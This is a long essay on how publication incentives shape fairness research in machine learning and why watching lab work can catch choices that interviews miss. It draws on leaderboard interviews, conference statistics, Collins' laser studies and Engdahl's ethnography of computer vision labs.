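Reviewers want different things in different parts of computer science. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) asked eight researchers how they use leaderboards, public rankings of language models based on test scores or users' votes. They recruited five doctoral students, a master's student and two postdoctoral researchers through a Canadian university and personal contacts.

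All three participants who worked on natural language processing said that reviewers expected comparisons with the best current models. The two researchers in human–computer interaction and the two in systems and privacy reported no such pressure. In human–computer interaction, reviewers accept that the model in a study may no longer be the newest when the paper appears. Reviewers in privacy research care more about formal guarantees. One participant said that reviewers sometimes asked why a paper had not used a larger model, which the participant's university did not have the computing power to run.

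The study included between one and three people from each field, so it cannot establish that the fields differ in general, as Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge. If they do differ, the usual explanation, pressure to publish, is not enough by itself, because privacy researchers have to publish too. That pressure favours whatever work the reviewers in a particular community accept, which need not involve leaderboards or metrics. A fairness researcher who submits a user study to a conference on human–computer interaction may face an equally tight deadline without having to beat anyone's score.

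The interviews also help a little to separate incentives from preferences. All eight participants doubted that the rankings were reliable, so the three language researchers seem to have made at least some of their comparisons because reviewers wanted them, not because they thought the rankings were good science.

Fashion may also influence which topics researchers choose. Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape*, surveyed 457 people who had recently published in leading software engineering venues. Of these, 58 per cent felt pressure to link their research to generative AI or to collaborate with AI researchers, and 55 per cent felt pressure to use and learn about it. One respondent complained in a written comment that a study without generative AI "is almost automatically considered invalid".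 Another thought that software engineering had become "a second-class AI community".

These percentages are hard to apply to publishing alone. The question about linking research to generative AI combined staying relevant, making progress in the field and securing funding, and one of the complaints concerned project proposals. The main figures also cover respondents who already used generative AI in their research, and people who feel pressure to use a tool are more likely to have adopted it. Still, many researchers in the survey reported outside pressure on their choice of topic. Such pressure could also bring people into fairness research when the subject is popular, as one senior researcher in the European interviews thought it already was.

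### What successful papers emphasised

Published papers offer evidence that does not depend on anyone's memory. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and a similar conference, ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences according to what the authors presented as desirable, such as speed or originality, adding new labels as they went along. Two people independently checked the judgements about social need and possible harm for 40 per cent of the papers, and they largely agreed.

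The papers overwhelmingly emphasised technical qualities:

| What the authors presented as desirable | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation (working on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

None of the papers mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Sixty-eight did not mention any social need or impact, and only four made a rigorous attempt to connect the research to one. One paper discussed possible negative effects, and another mentioned that there might be some. Of the papers from 2018 and 2019, 79 per cent had authors or funding from companies, nearly twice the share of ten years earlier. University labs probably had to compare their methods with those of much better-equipped competitors.

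These counts show what influential authors thought would impress their colleagues, but they are weaker evidence of what those authors cared about or did. Birhane and colleagues point out that researchers write conference papers to win reviewers' approval. Papers can also leave out much of the work, as when the conservation researcher disguised fieldwork as an application. The sample consists of machine learning's most successful papers, not typical ones, and was not meant to represent fairness research.

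A later study, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025), covers far more papers in much less depth. It uses 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022 in 86 venues. The researchers defined ten values, labelled 1,032 sentences by hand and used word lists to find the same values in the rest. Abstracts in computer vision emphasised performance, generalisability and novelty. Those in interdisciplinary fields, including human–computer interaction and the ethics of computing, emphasised novelty and efficiency less than abstracts in traditional fields did, and openness more, which included data sharing and reproducibility.

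This fits the differences that the leaderboard interviews suggested, on a much larger scale. But an abstract has little room for social context, and Birhane and colleagues warned that automatic methods find obvious values and miss subtle ones. Jiang and colleagues also put fairness, bias, privacy and ethics into one category, so privacy research alone could explain an increase in that category. Their data end in 2022, before most of the recent growth in language model research.

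A more recent argument concerns what reviewers consider good research. In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) say that AI researchers usually take rigour to mean applying mathematical and computational methods correctly, testing on large benchmarks and comparing against enough competitors. They argue that these expectations, along with costs and strict deadlines, influence which work gets done. They would also ask whether researchers have clearly defined what they are studying and whether the evidence supports their conclusions. A careful study of a dozen refused applicants could meet these criteria, but a comparison of ten corrections on the Adult dataset might not if the researchers claimed to have made lending fair.

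Their position paper relies on earlier literature rather than new data about reviewers. Reviewers are also right to ask for baselines when a paper proposes a new correction. These requests become harmful when a study has nothing sensible to compare, or when researchers avoid such studies because they expect reviewers to ask for baselines.

### New venues and separate tracks

Fairness researchers no longer have to rely on general machine learning conferences. The field's own conference, known as FAccT, received 725 full papers in 2024 and 812 in 2025, when it accepted 218 of them, according to FAccT (2025). In 2026 it received a record 985 and accepted 325, or 33 per cent, as FAccT (2026) reported. The accepted papers had the following main subjects:

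| Main subject | Accepted papers, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 |
| Power and practice | 40 |
| System development and deployment | 32 |
| Law and policy | 30 |
| Normative foundations and implications | 30 |

Researchers who study people's experiences or the exercise of power can evidently publish at the conference. These two subjects account for 118 papers, slightly more than evaluation. However, a paper's subject doesn't determine its method, so a paper about experiences could use survey data that somebody else collected. NeurIPS also accepted about 24 times as many main-track papers as the conference in 2025, although most of those were unrelated to fairness.

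FAccT has also made it easier to work across disciplines. Authors can submit a Word document instead of using LaTeX, the typesetting system that most computer scientists know. They can also present a paper without publishing it in the proceedings, which helps a sociologist whose field expects journal articles. Differing expectations about where to publish are an obstacle in joint projects. One researcher whom Majumdar and colleagues interviewed was grateful that a partner in public health was happy to publish in computer science venues, and said that people in many other disciplines would not be.

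Other conferences have added separate tracks with their own reviewers or criteria, such as the AAAI, IJCAI and KDD tracks for AI with a social purpose. Interviewees told Majumdar and colleagues that conditions had improved, and that expectations in these tracks were beginning to reflect the trade-off between novelty and usefulness.

NeurIPS introduced a track for position papers in 2025. It reported receiving nearly 700 submissions, considering 496 and accepting 40, about 8 per cent of those considered. Under the 2026 call, the track allows a wider range of methods than the other tracks and reviewers judge significance differently, but they still assess novelty. The track is for papers that argue about what people should do, so it suits a critique of fairness metrics better than a study based on a year of interviews.

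Journals accept papers all year, so researchers can use them to avoid the annual deadline. NeurIPS lets authors present articles from three journals at the conference, and NeurIPS (2026) announced 88 such papers this year. The three journals specialise in machine learning and statistics, so this option mainly helps researchers whose work is technical but takes a long time.

None of these options helps a student much if hiring committees do not value them. According to the analysis of software engineering research, conferences, universities and employers all maintain the pressure, so changing one of them will not be enough. One proposal in the analysis, from the computer scientist Brian Randell, is to limit how many research articles a person may submit in a decade. This would remove the advantage of writing three quick papers instead of one slow one, but only if the limit applied to everyone.

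### Do the rules change the research?

Conferences have also tried to make all authors think about social effects. In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring a statement on broader impacts, and it later moved the question into a checklist. The organisers reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing, according to the instructions reproduced in *FormCoach* (2025). But authors may answer "No" as long as they give a reason, and the instructions ask for only one or two sentences.

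The checklist asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society, and its guidelines mention technology that could make unfair decisions about specific groups. *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (2026), a theoretical paper, answers "No" and explains that any effects would be indirect. *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events* (2026) answers "not applicable" and states, "There is no societal impact of the work performed."

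Both answers may be reasonable, and according to the guidelines, many papers are expected to be foundational research. Two papers cannot show how most authors respond, but they do show that researchers can satisfy the rule in a minute without changing anything about a project. Authors complete the checklist when they submit, usually after finishing the experiments. In October, NeurIPS (2026) announced its latest initiative, which is to ask authors of accepted papers for a plain-language summary of up to 150 words. The summaries may help journalists, but they cannot affect research that the conference has already accepted.

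A rule could still work indirectly if researchers expect the question and plan for it. Testing this would require comparing projects from before and after the rule, including how many involved participants, and making the same comparison for similar labs that publish elsewhere. Repeating Birhane's counts on recent papers would be less convincing. Authors now write about social effects partly to answer a question on the form, so the counts would probably rise even if no projects had changed.

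FAccT's new revision stage offers slightly better evidence that a rule can affect more than what researchers write on a form. In 2026, reviewers accepted 109 papers immediately and asked for revisions to another 304. They later accepted 216 of these, and the programme chairs thought that many had improved significantly. However, this is the organisers' own judgement, and they did not separate changes to the argument from changes to the research. Authors had three and a half weeks to revise, which is long enough to add an analysis or withdraw an excessive claim, but rarely long enough to get ethics approval and recruit more participants.

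### Why researchers may blame time instead

The survey of AI safety and ethics researchers by Bo and colleagues seems to contradict this explanation. Respondents rated career and publication effects at only about 1 out of 4 as barriers to research with human participants, far below lack of time and money. If publishing determined what people studied, respondents might be expected to rate these effects higher.

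They may be right. Most were recruited through a conference for people interested in working across disciplines, and many may already publish in venues that welcome such research. For a researcher who can submit an interview study to FAccT, the main difficulty may well be funding the study.

The survey also rated time and publication as separate barriers, though they may be partly the same problem. A doctoral student who has six months for a paper does not have time for a nine-month study, but the six-month limit comes partly from the need to publish. That student could truthfully give time a high rating and publication a low one. The survey therefore cannot show how much of the lack of time comes from publishing rather than teaching, grant applications or other causes.

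Researchers may also have stopped noticing the incentive. Someone who learned as a student to choose projects that fit the conference calendar may no longer see the calendar as pressure and may just consider slow projects impractical. The software engineering survey is consistent with this, since many respondents noticed the recent pressure to work on generative AI, whereas the pressure to publish has been there throughout their careers. But the two surveys asked different people different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

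No survey result could count against this argument if it treats high ratings as evidence that incentives matter and low ratings as evidence that people have adapted to them. The argument needs predictions that could turn out wrong. For example, if people gradually stop noticing the incentive, new doctoral students should rate it higher than experienced researchers in the same lab, and their ratings should fall over the years. If newcomers rate it low from the beginning, adaptation is a much less likely explanation.

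Researchers' choices could provide stronger evidence than their opinions. An experimenter could describe pairs of hypothetical fairness projects that differ in length, cost and chance of publication, and ask researchers which they would start. If they consistently reject a well-funded interview study once its chance of publication falls, publication matters to them, even if they rate it as a minor barrier. However, people may take more risks on a questionnaire than in their own careers.

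Tenure offers a more realistic test, because a professor who gets it has less to lose from a year without papers. A change towards slower projects afterwards would suggest that the incentive had been holding them back. No change would be harder to interpret, since the professor may never have wanted to do fieldwork, may have kept old habits, or may still need papers for students who don't have jobs yet. Publication lists are not enough to distinguish these explanations because they omit the projects that a lab considered and dropped. Researchers would need to record those decisions when they make them, before they forget the alternatives.

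## Why watch researchers as well as interview them?

An observer who spends months in a lab can record which projects its members consider and drop, and how they make many smaller decisions. This method, laboratory ethnography, takes much longer than interviews, so it is worth doing only if interviews miss something important.

Interviews can miss things for three reasons. Researchers know how to do some things they can't explain. They could easily describe other things but never mention them because they have become routine. And when researchers explain past decisions, they often make a confused process sound more orderly than it was. A well-chosen question can bring out a routine habit, but not knowledge that nobody can put into words, and asking researchers to justify a decision may only encourage them to make it sound more orderly.

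### The laser builders

The idea that scientists have tacit knowledge comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, as the sociologist Harry Collins noted in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). Polanyi summarized it as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot say how.

Collins described a good example among physicists in *The TEA Set* (1974). A Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser in early 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British labs that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members, usually with a tour of the lab, and later interviewed people at five North American labs that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

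Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Labs that succeeded had visited or telephoned a lab with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Twice, people told him that they had tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

Collins later explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* that one cause of failure was too long a wire between a large capacitor and the laser's top electrode. The extra length made the wire's inductance, or resistance to changes in the current, too high for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor near the electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long.

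The experts did not always know what mattered either. One lab passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another lab found such electrodes impossible to make. But lasers worked at a British lab that had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and at an American one that had used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Some of the silence was deliberate, because the labs were competing. One scientist claimed to have always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". But secrecy cannot explain the silence about the electrodes, because the lab that supplied the equations did not know that a banister rail would work as one.

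Collins discovered all this through interviews, which somewhat weakens the case for long observation. But the physicists knew that something was missing from the instructions, because a laser either works or it doesn't. Fairness research seldom has such a clear test. A program that leaves out a group of people runs as smoothly as one that includes them, so nobody has a reason to look for what went unsaid. Collins also admitted that his case probably suited his argument unusually well, because the technique was too new for anyone to have learned it as a student.

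Reliance on tacit knowledge can also delay efforts to repeat established measurements. Western physicists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, a measure of how slowly its vibrations die away. Collins, who observed some of the experimental work in Glasgow, attributed at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge. In a later book, which Taber (2013) reviewed, Collins argued that an important kind of tacit knowledge belongs to a whole society rather than to individuals. If some of a lab's knowledge is of this kind, interviewing its members one at a time is a poor way to find it.

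### Habits and tidy reasons

Researchers could easily describe much of what interviews miss. For example, a researcher who always replaces missing incomes with the average has no reason to mention it, and an interviewer who has never seen it done will not ask.

People also describe themselves as they would like to be. In *Talk Is Cheap*, Jerolmack and Khan (2014) retell a case from the 1950s in which factory workers exaggerated how often they attended union meetings. The sociologist who had observed them thought they had answered a different question, such as how often they pictured themselves attending or how often they ought to. Similarly, a professor who explains how her lab chooses a fairness metric may describe how a good lab would choose one.

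Forgetting makes this worse. Collins quotes a theoretical physicist who said that six months after hearing an idea, people forget who suggested it. Fahimi and colleagues recommended observing labs partly for this reason.

### The dispute over talk and action

Sociologists have argued about interviews and observation since at least 1957, when Howard Becker and Blanche Geer made the case for participant observation. In this method, the researcher joins the daily life of the people under study. Becker and Geer called it "the most complete form of the sociological datum" (quoted in Jerolmack and Khan). An observer sees an event and what came before and after it, and hears both participants and bystanders explain it before, during and afterwards. An interviewer usually hears one person's account, later and somewhere else. Becker and Geer wanted interviewers to check their inferences against observation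 where possible, and otherwise to draw conclusions only about what their data directly described.

Martin Trow replied that different methods produce different kinds of data for different questions. On this view, calling one method the most complete makes little sense, because the choice of method depends on what the researcher wants to know.

Jerolmack and Khan accept Trow's point but think that many sociologists ignore its consequences. They say that researchers regularly commit the "attitudinal fallacy" of inferring what people do in a situation from what they say about it. Their best example is a study of American employers by Pager and Quillian. In a survey, 61.7 per cent said they would be likely to hire a black applicant with a criminal record. When such men applied for jobs, only 14.7 per cent got a call back.

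In a study from the 1930s, by contrast, businesses acted more tolerantly than they said they would. Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, and in 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds they were turned away once. When he contacted the same businesses six months later, only one said it would accept a Chinese guest. The person who answered may not have been the one who had met the couple, so the comparison is imperfect. But the two studies together suggest that researchers cannot correct for talk by assuming that people always exaggerate their tolerance. Talk is also sometimes a good guide to behaviour, and Jerolmack and Khan report correlations as high as 0.85 between what people say and do about voting.

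Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, argue that it is too narrow to ask only whether attitudes predict behaviour. They use interviews to study how people classify others, what they admire and what futures they imagine. They also point out that watching an act does not reveal why somebody did it. An observer who sees a student delete a column, for instance, cannot tell from that alone whether the student thought it was irrelevant, found it embarrassing or was following the supervisor's instructions.

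Interviews also make it easier to compare groups. Lamont interviewed upper-middle-class men in France and the United States and matched them by education and occupation. An observer has less control over whom they meet. Lamont and Swidler cite a study that followed two groups of young men, one black and one white, in a single American housing project. They ask how the comparison would have turned out if the researcher had met different young men.

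Talk can also influence what people do later. Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, argues that talking about a project often helps to set up collective action in support of it. A professor who keeps telling colleagues that the lab should work with borrowers may eventually have to work with them.

Observation is the better method for finding out what researchers do with a dataset, who speaks in a meeting and what happens when a result looks wrong. Jerolmack and Khan have the stronger argument on these questions. Interviews, which Lamont and Swidler defend, are better for learning what researchers mean by fairness, which projects they would like to do and how conditions differ between 30 labs. They are also the only practical way to learn about a decision from ten years ago that left no record. The best way to learn the reasons for a recent choice is probably to watch it being made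 and then ask about it. Few people on either side would object to combining the methods, since ethnographers usually conduct interviews and interviewers often observe.

### Observing people who work on screens

A visitor to a biology lab can see people handling samples, but in a computing lab most people just seem to be typing. *Programming Visuals, Visualising Programs* (Brooker, Sharrock and Greiffenhagen, 2019) quotes two researchers who complained that the software project they studied involved "little overt, bodily behaviour to be observed: only mouse and keyboard use".

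An observer can start with the meetings where students present results, because the supervisor's questions show what counts as a problem in that lab. If the supervisor asks about accuracy every week but never about the size of the smallest group, students will learn to prepare accuracy figures.

The lab's code history is another source. Most programmers use software that stores each version they save, with the time and the person's name, so an observer can see when a line that removes a group first appeared. The lab's chat may contain the reason. But if a student tries five ways of grouping people and saves one, the code history contains only that one. A screen recording would show the other four. When a coding agent writes the program, the observer also needs a record of the student's instructions and the agent's actions, since the agent may have made a choice that the student never noticed.

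Asking students about a choice as they make it helps to fill in their reasons. The answer is still only the student's account, but the student is less likely to have forgotten the alternatives than in an interview months later.

Observers write all this up in field notes, ideally on the same day, and keep what happened separate from what they think it means. *Social Research Glossary* (Harvey, 2012) summarises several checks that Becker proposed in 1958 for such evidence. An observer should consider whether the speaker is credible, whether the speaker volunteered the remark or was answering a question, whether the remark was made in private or in front of a group, and what part the observer plays in that group. Suppose a student calls a fairness metric meaningless over coffee but defends it in front of the supervisor. The observer should record both remarks and where the student made them,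 without assuming that only the private one is sincere.

Becker also wanted observers to count how often something happened and to search for cases that contradicted their explanation. In a fairness lab, an observer could count how many times researchers removed a group and how often anyone discussed the removal. Harvey thinks Becker overstated the resemblance to statistics. A count from one lab cannot give a rate for the field, but it does keep an observer from basing a theory on one memorable event.

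### An astrophysicist's mistake

Brooker and colleagues recorded about 20 hours of video over several days. They analysed one working day of a postgraduate student in astrophysics, whom they call HR. He was writing a program to recognise gravitational lenses, which occur when the gravity of a massive object, such as a galaxy, bends the light from an object behind it. HR had 2,148 images, and his program could not classify about a fifth of them. He went through the images himself and clicked on the two peaks of radiation in each to mark where the program should search.

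HR then put the results of the old and new versions side by side. The new version seemed to produce fewer errors, but when he compared individual rows, he found that it failed on several images the old version had classified. The old version had given a particularly strong result for image 19, so HR opened that image to see whether it was ambiguous. It was obviously a lens, which meant the fault had to be in the program or in the information he had given it.

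He compared the stored positions of his clicks with a magnified view of the image and found that they were some distance from the peaks. He had rushed the job and would have to redo it.

If someone had interviewed HR a few months later, he might have said that he marked the peaks by hand and then made the marks more accurate. That would have been true, but it would have left out that the new version had looked like an improvement and that he found the mistake only by checking individual rows. The video also shows habits that hardly anyone would think to mention. HR highlighted a piece of code before switching windows so that he could find his place again. He set aside one "nice" image, in which the arm of a galaxy was visible, to test the program because he was fairly sure it was a lens.

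Some of these details matter more than others. Highlighting code saves a few seconds, while checking rows determined whether HR noticed that his data were bad. An observer needs to understand the work to tell the difference, and without that understanding would mostly have seen someone clicking on blurry dots. Brooker learned Python programming and some undergraduate mathematics, and attended lectures from all four years of a physics degree. Even then, Brooker had to keep learning to understand things in the video that had gone unnoticed before.

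The study covers one student on one day, so it cannot show how often researchers make or catch such mistakes. But it does show that an observer can follow solitary work on a screen closely enough to trace a result back to a few careless clicks. HR talked about what he was doing, and some of his reasoning would have been much harder to follow if he had worked in silence.

### What an observer might catch in fairness research

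Fairness researchers make many small choices of this kind. The examples below are invented, but several involve practices that are common in published papers.

| Choice | What an observer might see | What the researcher might say later |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a small group | A student deletes 50 people because the toolkit accepts only two groups | We cleaned the data |
| Splitting customers at age 25 | The student copies the line from another lab's code | This is the standard cut-off |
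| Choosing a metric | The student calculates six and keeps the one that improved most | This metric suited the task |
| Ending the experiment | The gap falls below the figure in a rival paper on the day before the deadline | The model had reached a good balance |
| Leaving out affected people | Somebody suggests interviews in a meeting, and the conversation moves on | Nothing, because nobody remembers making a decision |

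Published papers show that researchers drop groups from their data, as most of the COMPAS studies that Simson and colleagues examined did. But papers and code rarely show whether anyone hesitated over that decision, or who would have objected if they had known about it.

An observer might also notice patterns that the researchers have not. HR looked for a mistake because his new version had failed on an easy image. Suppose a fairness lab checks its code carefully whenever a correction fails, but accepts the result whenever the correction works. The lab will then fix mistakes that make corrections look bad but miss those that make them look good, so its papers will overstate how well corrections work. Interviews might not reveal this, because each researcher could honestly say that they check their code.

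Observation is most useful when nobody yet knows which questions to ask. An interviewer who already knows about these choices may not need to watch for them. They could open the student's code and ask what happened to the missing racial groups, which would take an hour instead of a month. Observation is also the best way to study the last example in the table, because a suggestion that nobody takes up leaves no trace in the code.

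### The argument for ethnography in AI labs

Seah (2020) made a more general argument for this kind of research in *Nose to Glass*. Researchers had produced many tools for responsible AI, which Seah defines as AI that is safe, secure and socially beneficial. Few people used these tools, which included methods for explaining models and standard forms for documenting datasets. Some critics blamed the effort involved. Seah thought this explanation incomplete, because whether a team tries a new tool depends on its routines, its incentives and the organisation's norms as well as on individual decisions.

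Earlier studies had mostly interviewed practitioners from many companies. Seah considered these studies useful for learning how people understood their jobs, but they separated individuals from their teams. Seah therefore proposed adding observation and the study of documents to find out how people come to treat some practices as responsible. Interviews have remained much more common, at least in research on companies. In one count of 161 such studies, 106 used interviews and three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people while they work.

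*Nose to Glass* is a short proposal and reports no fieldwork. Seah only hypothesizes, for example, that disagreements about the future of AI may affect which tools a team adopts. The argument also covers both universities and industry, and a company with a product to sell may have stronger reasons than a university lab to ignore a new form. Still, whether a team adopts a tool depends on what happens between its members, and one member's account is weak evidence of that.

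### Access and other costs

The title of Seah's paper refers to researchers standing outside AI labs with their noses pressed against the glass. Labs may turn them away because the work is sensitive or nobody has time to look after a visitor. Seah also expected observers to need technical knowledge, though they could learn some of it by staying until they could talk competently with the people doing the work.

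An observer's technical knowledge may make access harder. One lab let Collins see equipment it had hidden from a visiting scientist, presumably because Collins was not a competitor. A computer scientist who observes another fairness lab would understand the code sooner than a sociologist would, but might be working on the same problem. The lab could reasonably worry about revealing its unpublished ideas.

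Observation also raises problems of confidentiality and consent. A screen recording may contain a bank's customer records, or messages from colleagues who never agreed to take part. If the bank forbids recording, the observer has to stop just when the researchers start using real data. Removing names may not protect people in a lab of six, where everyone can guess which student made a careless mistake. Students especially may find it hard to refuse if their supervisor has already welcomed the observer.

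Observers can also change what they study. If an observer asks a student why 50 people have just disappeared from the dataset, the student may put them back. Waiting until the end of the day would avoid this, but by then the student may have forgotten the reason or thought of a better one. Replaying the recording together might help. People may also become less guarded once they are used to the observer, which is one reason to stay for months. Collins once deliberately told a lab about useful progress at another, but this changed nothing because the lab didn't try to contact the other one.

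Observation takes so much time that one person can study only a few labs. A year in a single lab may give a detailed picture of an unusual group, such as one with a very generous supervisor or a bank that is especially willing to cooperate. Seah suggested comparing several sites, including some in countries that AI researchers tend to overlook, and warned that studies of a few prominent institutions could crowd out other perspectives. But access to each additional site has to be negotiated separately, and the labs that agree may be the ones most comfortable with how they work.

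The observer's own views are another source of error. When Geer began studying college students, she was not well disposed towards them, but she soon began to take their side. According to Harvey, Geer thought this sympathy faded quickly after she left, and that talking to co-workers helped. An observer in a fairness lab may similarly start to accept that there is never time for interviews. Another may arrive convinced that metrics are an evasion and interpret every calculation that way.

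Readers can't easily check which of these has happened. Becker admitted that readers "commonly and justifiably complain" about how little qualitative researchers tell them about their evidence. He proposed that researchers describe each stage of how they reached their conclusions, so that others could criticise it. Video also helps, because a second person can watch the same footage and disagree with the observer. This is only possible if the lab allows the observer to share the video.

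Observers can't see some decisions being made. On the way home, a student may think of interviewing refused loan applicants, work out that it would take too long and never mention it. The observer would see only the student opening the Adult dataset the next morning.

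## What unspoken routines have observers found in machine learning labs?

Many of the decisions that affect fairness happen during ordinary model building, when nobody has fairness in mind. Ethnographers have watched AI researchers at work since the 1980s. Isak Engdahl's sociology dissertation at Lund University, *Pixels and Weights* (2025), gives a detailed recent account of work in computer vision, the part of AI that deals with images. Engdahl was not studying fairness research, so most of the dissertation's implications for it are inferred.

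### Four years of fieldwork

Engdahl's fieldwork lasted about four years, with varying intensity, and included 36 interviews. At the main site, a leading academic lab in the United States, Engdahl watched daily work for a month and followed the lab's papers, talks and code online before and after. Engdahl also spent 14 months following a group of universities and a large technology company that had built a dataset of everyday activities. Engdahl did this mostly online, through interviews, recorded workshops, a forum and the project's code records. The fieldwork also covered three other academic labs, two in Sweden and one in the United States, that were adapting existing models to track birds, plan radiation therapy and recognise cars.

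Engdahl took programming courses to understand the work, and sometimes sat beside a researcher who described what was happening on the screen. But most of the observations come from meetings and talks in which researchers showed one another images, graphs and code. So the dissertation is better evidence of how researchers judge a model together than of what they do alone.

### Joining ready-made parts

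Researchers in the American lab often built systems by joining existing components, so that the output of one became the input of the next. Engdahl calls this pipeline welding. It involved a lot of articulation work, which here meant coordinating pieces of software as well as people.

One team wanted to predict a dancer's next move. A program collected online videos of couples dancing, and other software estimated the three-dimensional position of each body from the flat images. One researcher called these estimates a "pseudo ground truth" because the team would treat them as correct. A neural network then divided the movements into short pieces and gave each piece a number from a fixed list. A second network, of the kind used in language models, learned which number usually came next. The researchers then turned the predictions back into moving figures and looked at them.

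Another team wanted people to search a three-dimensional scene by typing, for example, "find the red chair". The researchers combined a network that reconstructs scenes from photographs with CLIP, a ready-made model that matches images with text. CLIP's output for a close-up of a coffee cup was quite different from its output for a wider view of the table, so the team added an older technique that processes an image at several scales, a solution one researcher called "brute force".

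Engdahl points out that each step limits what the next can do. In fairness research, this means that an early component can settle who belongs to which group before anyone calculates a metric. Suppose a bank does not record ethnicity, so a lab uses software that guesses it from applicants' names. There are 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and the bank approves 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. If the software puts a random fifth of each group in the wrong one, the lab will calculate these approval rates:

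Labelled A: (0.8 × 60%) + (0.2 × 40%) = 56%

Labelled B: (0.8 × 40%) + (0.2 × 60%) = 44%

The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 12, although the bank has treated everyone as before. The lab would probably not notice, because the pipeline runs without an error. The search team discovered CLIP's problem with scale because it affected whether searches worked. A search for "the nurse" that always highlighted a woman would still return an answer, so nobody would need to fix it to finish the project.

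### Models nobody can fully explain

Once a pipeline runs, researchers must work out what the model is doing. A neural network stores what it has learned in a huge number of adjustable values, called weights, which people cannot read as reasons for its output. Engdahl calls the settings in which researchers interpret such a model "awareness contexts". These range from watching a graph update during training to discussing a strange picture in a meeting. One researcher said that some experiments showed "the behavior of the black box, but not necessarily why it works".

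In one meeting, the group looked at a generated figure that moved in a snake-like S shape. Someone asked whether the shape was in the training data or whether the model had learned to produce it. The researcher replied that it was "something I wrote myself", but had not checked whether the training data also contained the shape. In another discussion, a member noticed that a model had turned one building in the background into two, and the group discussed whether the data or the model's design had caused this.

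These conversations worked well for errors that looked odd. Anyone can spot a building that wrongly appears twice. But a credit model that wrongly refuses more women than men produces an ordinary list of approvals and refusals, and no single line looks wrong. The graphs that researchers watch during training may not help either, since they usually show averages. Suppose a group makes up 2 per cent of the data, and the model's error rate for that group doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. If the rate for everyone else stays at 10 per cent, the overall rate rises only to 10.2 per cent.

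Engdahl argues that researchers do not need a full explanation to continue their work, and that other scientists also study things they can only partly observe. This is a sensible defence of everyday lab work, but it is less reassuring to someone denied a loan, who may want to know why she was denied and not just that the model usually performs well.

### Tricks, hacks and an average body

The researchers had their own words for judging technical choices. A "trick" was a clever way to make something work, while a "hack" was a quick fix without much theory behind it. The same solution could be called either, and one researcher told Engdahl that people said "hack" to belittle an idea and "trick" to be neutral.

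Many tricks never appeared in papers. Researchers picked them up in conversation or from notes accompanying somebody's code, such as advice to make a model learn in smaller steps when the scene is large. One researcher said that tricks were hard to list because they seemed obvious to the people who wrote the papers. Interviews tend to miss tacit practices like these, although the researchers could describe individual tricks when Engdahl asked.

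At one meeting, a group discussed its attempt to reconstruct people's movements from several cameras. The figures came out too large or too small. One proposal was to scale the system to an average human height, and another was to use a new tool that estimated depth. Some thought the tool too untested, and somebody called it a hack. The group postponed it and chose methods that members trusted to produce results within the project's timetable.

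According to Engdahl, the group discussed reliability, novelty and time. But choosing an average height also involves an assumption about whose bodies the system will measure correctly. If the average is 170 centimetres, the system will estimate a 150-centimetre person as about 13 per cent too large. That may not matter in an animation, but it could in a safety system that estimates how far away a child is. A paper might mention the average in half a sentence, or it might appear only in the code.

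Removing such assumptions from the code would not necessarily make the system fairer. Some members of the lab preferred models with few built-in rules, citing the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that learning from large amounts of data works better in the long run. But a model trained mostly on videos of adults could learn an assumption about body size even if no one wrote a height into the code. An outsider can find and question a number in the code much more easily than an assumption spread across millions of weights.

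### Adapting a borrowed model

Labs also adapt whole models that others have trained. A senior researcher in Scandinavia told Engdahl that training a network from scratch was something "almost no one does anymore". The American car project, led by a researcher Engdahl calls Maria, started with a free object-detection model. Maria's group wanted dashboard cameras to identify passing cars and estimate their carbon emissions. The group expanded a public dataset's 152 types of car to 4,900, partly by separating car models by year. It also decided to ignore anything more than 15 metres from the camera. Engdahl considered this limit fairly arbitrary, but Maria explained it by the system's purpose.

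Maria's purpose determined how much detail was worth recording. Cars of the same model but different years may have different emissions, so the group collected and labelled thousands of types. Fairness researchers who reduce six racial categories to two often say that their methods or sample sizes require it, and sometimes that is true. The car project suggests that they may also merge categories because the differences don't matter to the result they want. The comparison is limited because anyone can download pictures of cars, while data on race are sensitive and often legally protected.

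The bird project shows who is likely to notice a certain kind of error. John, a biologist, was using cameras to follow individual seabirds and measure how long they left their chicks alone. The software drew a box with an identity number around each bird. When the birds huddled together, often because another species was attacking them, the numbers switched from one bird to another.

John showed the problem to a group of computer vision researchers. They suggested changes to the model, but none seemed to solve the problem. John then mentioned that an infrared camera had recorded the birds' feet heating up when they returned from fishing. One of the researchers realised that hot feet could help distinguish a newly arrived intruder from the birds already there. They agreed to equip one of the 40 cameras with a heat sensor and to use its data to improve the rest.

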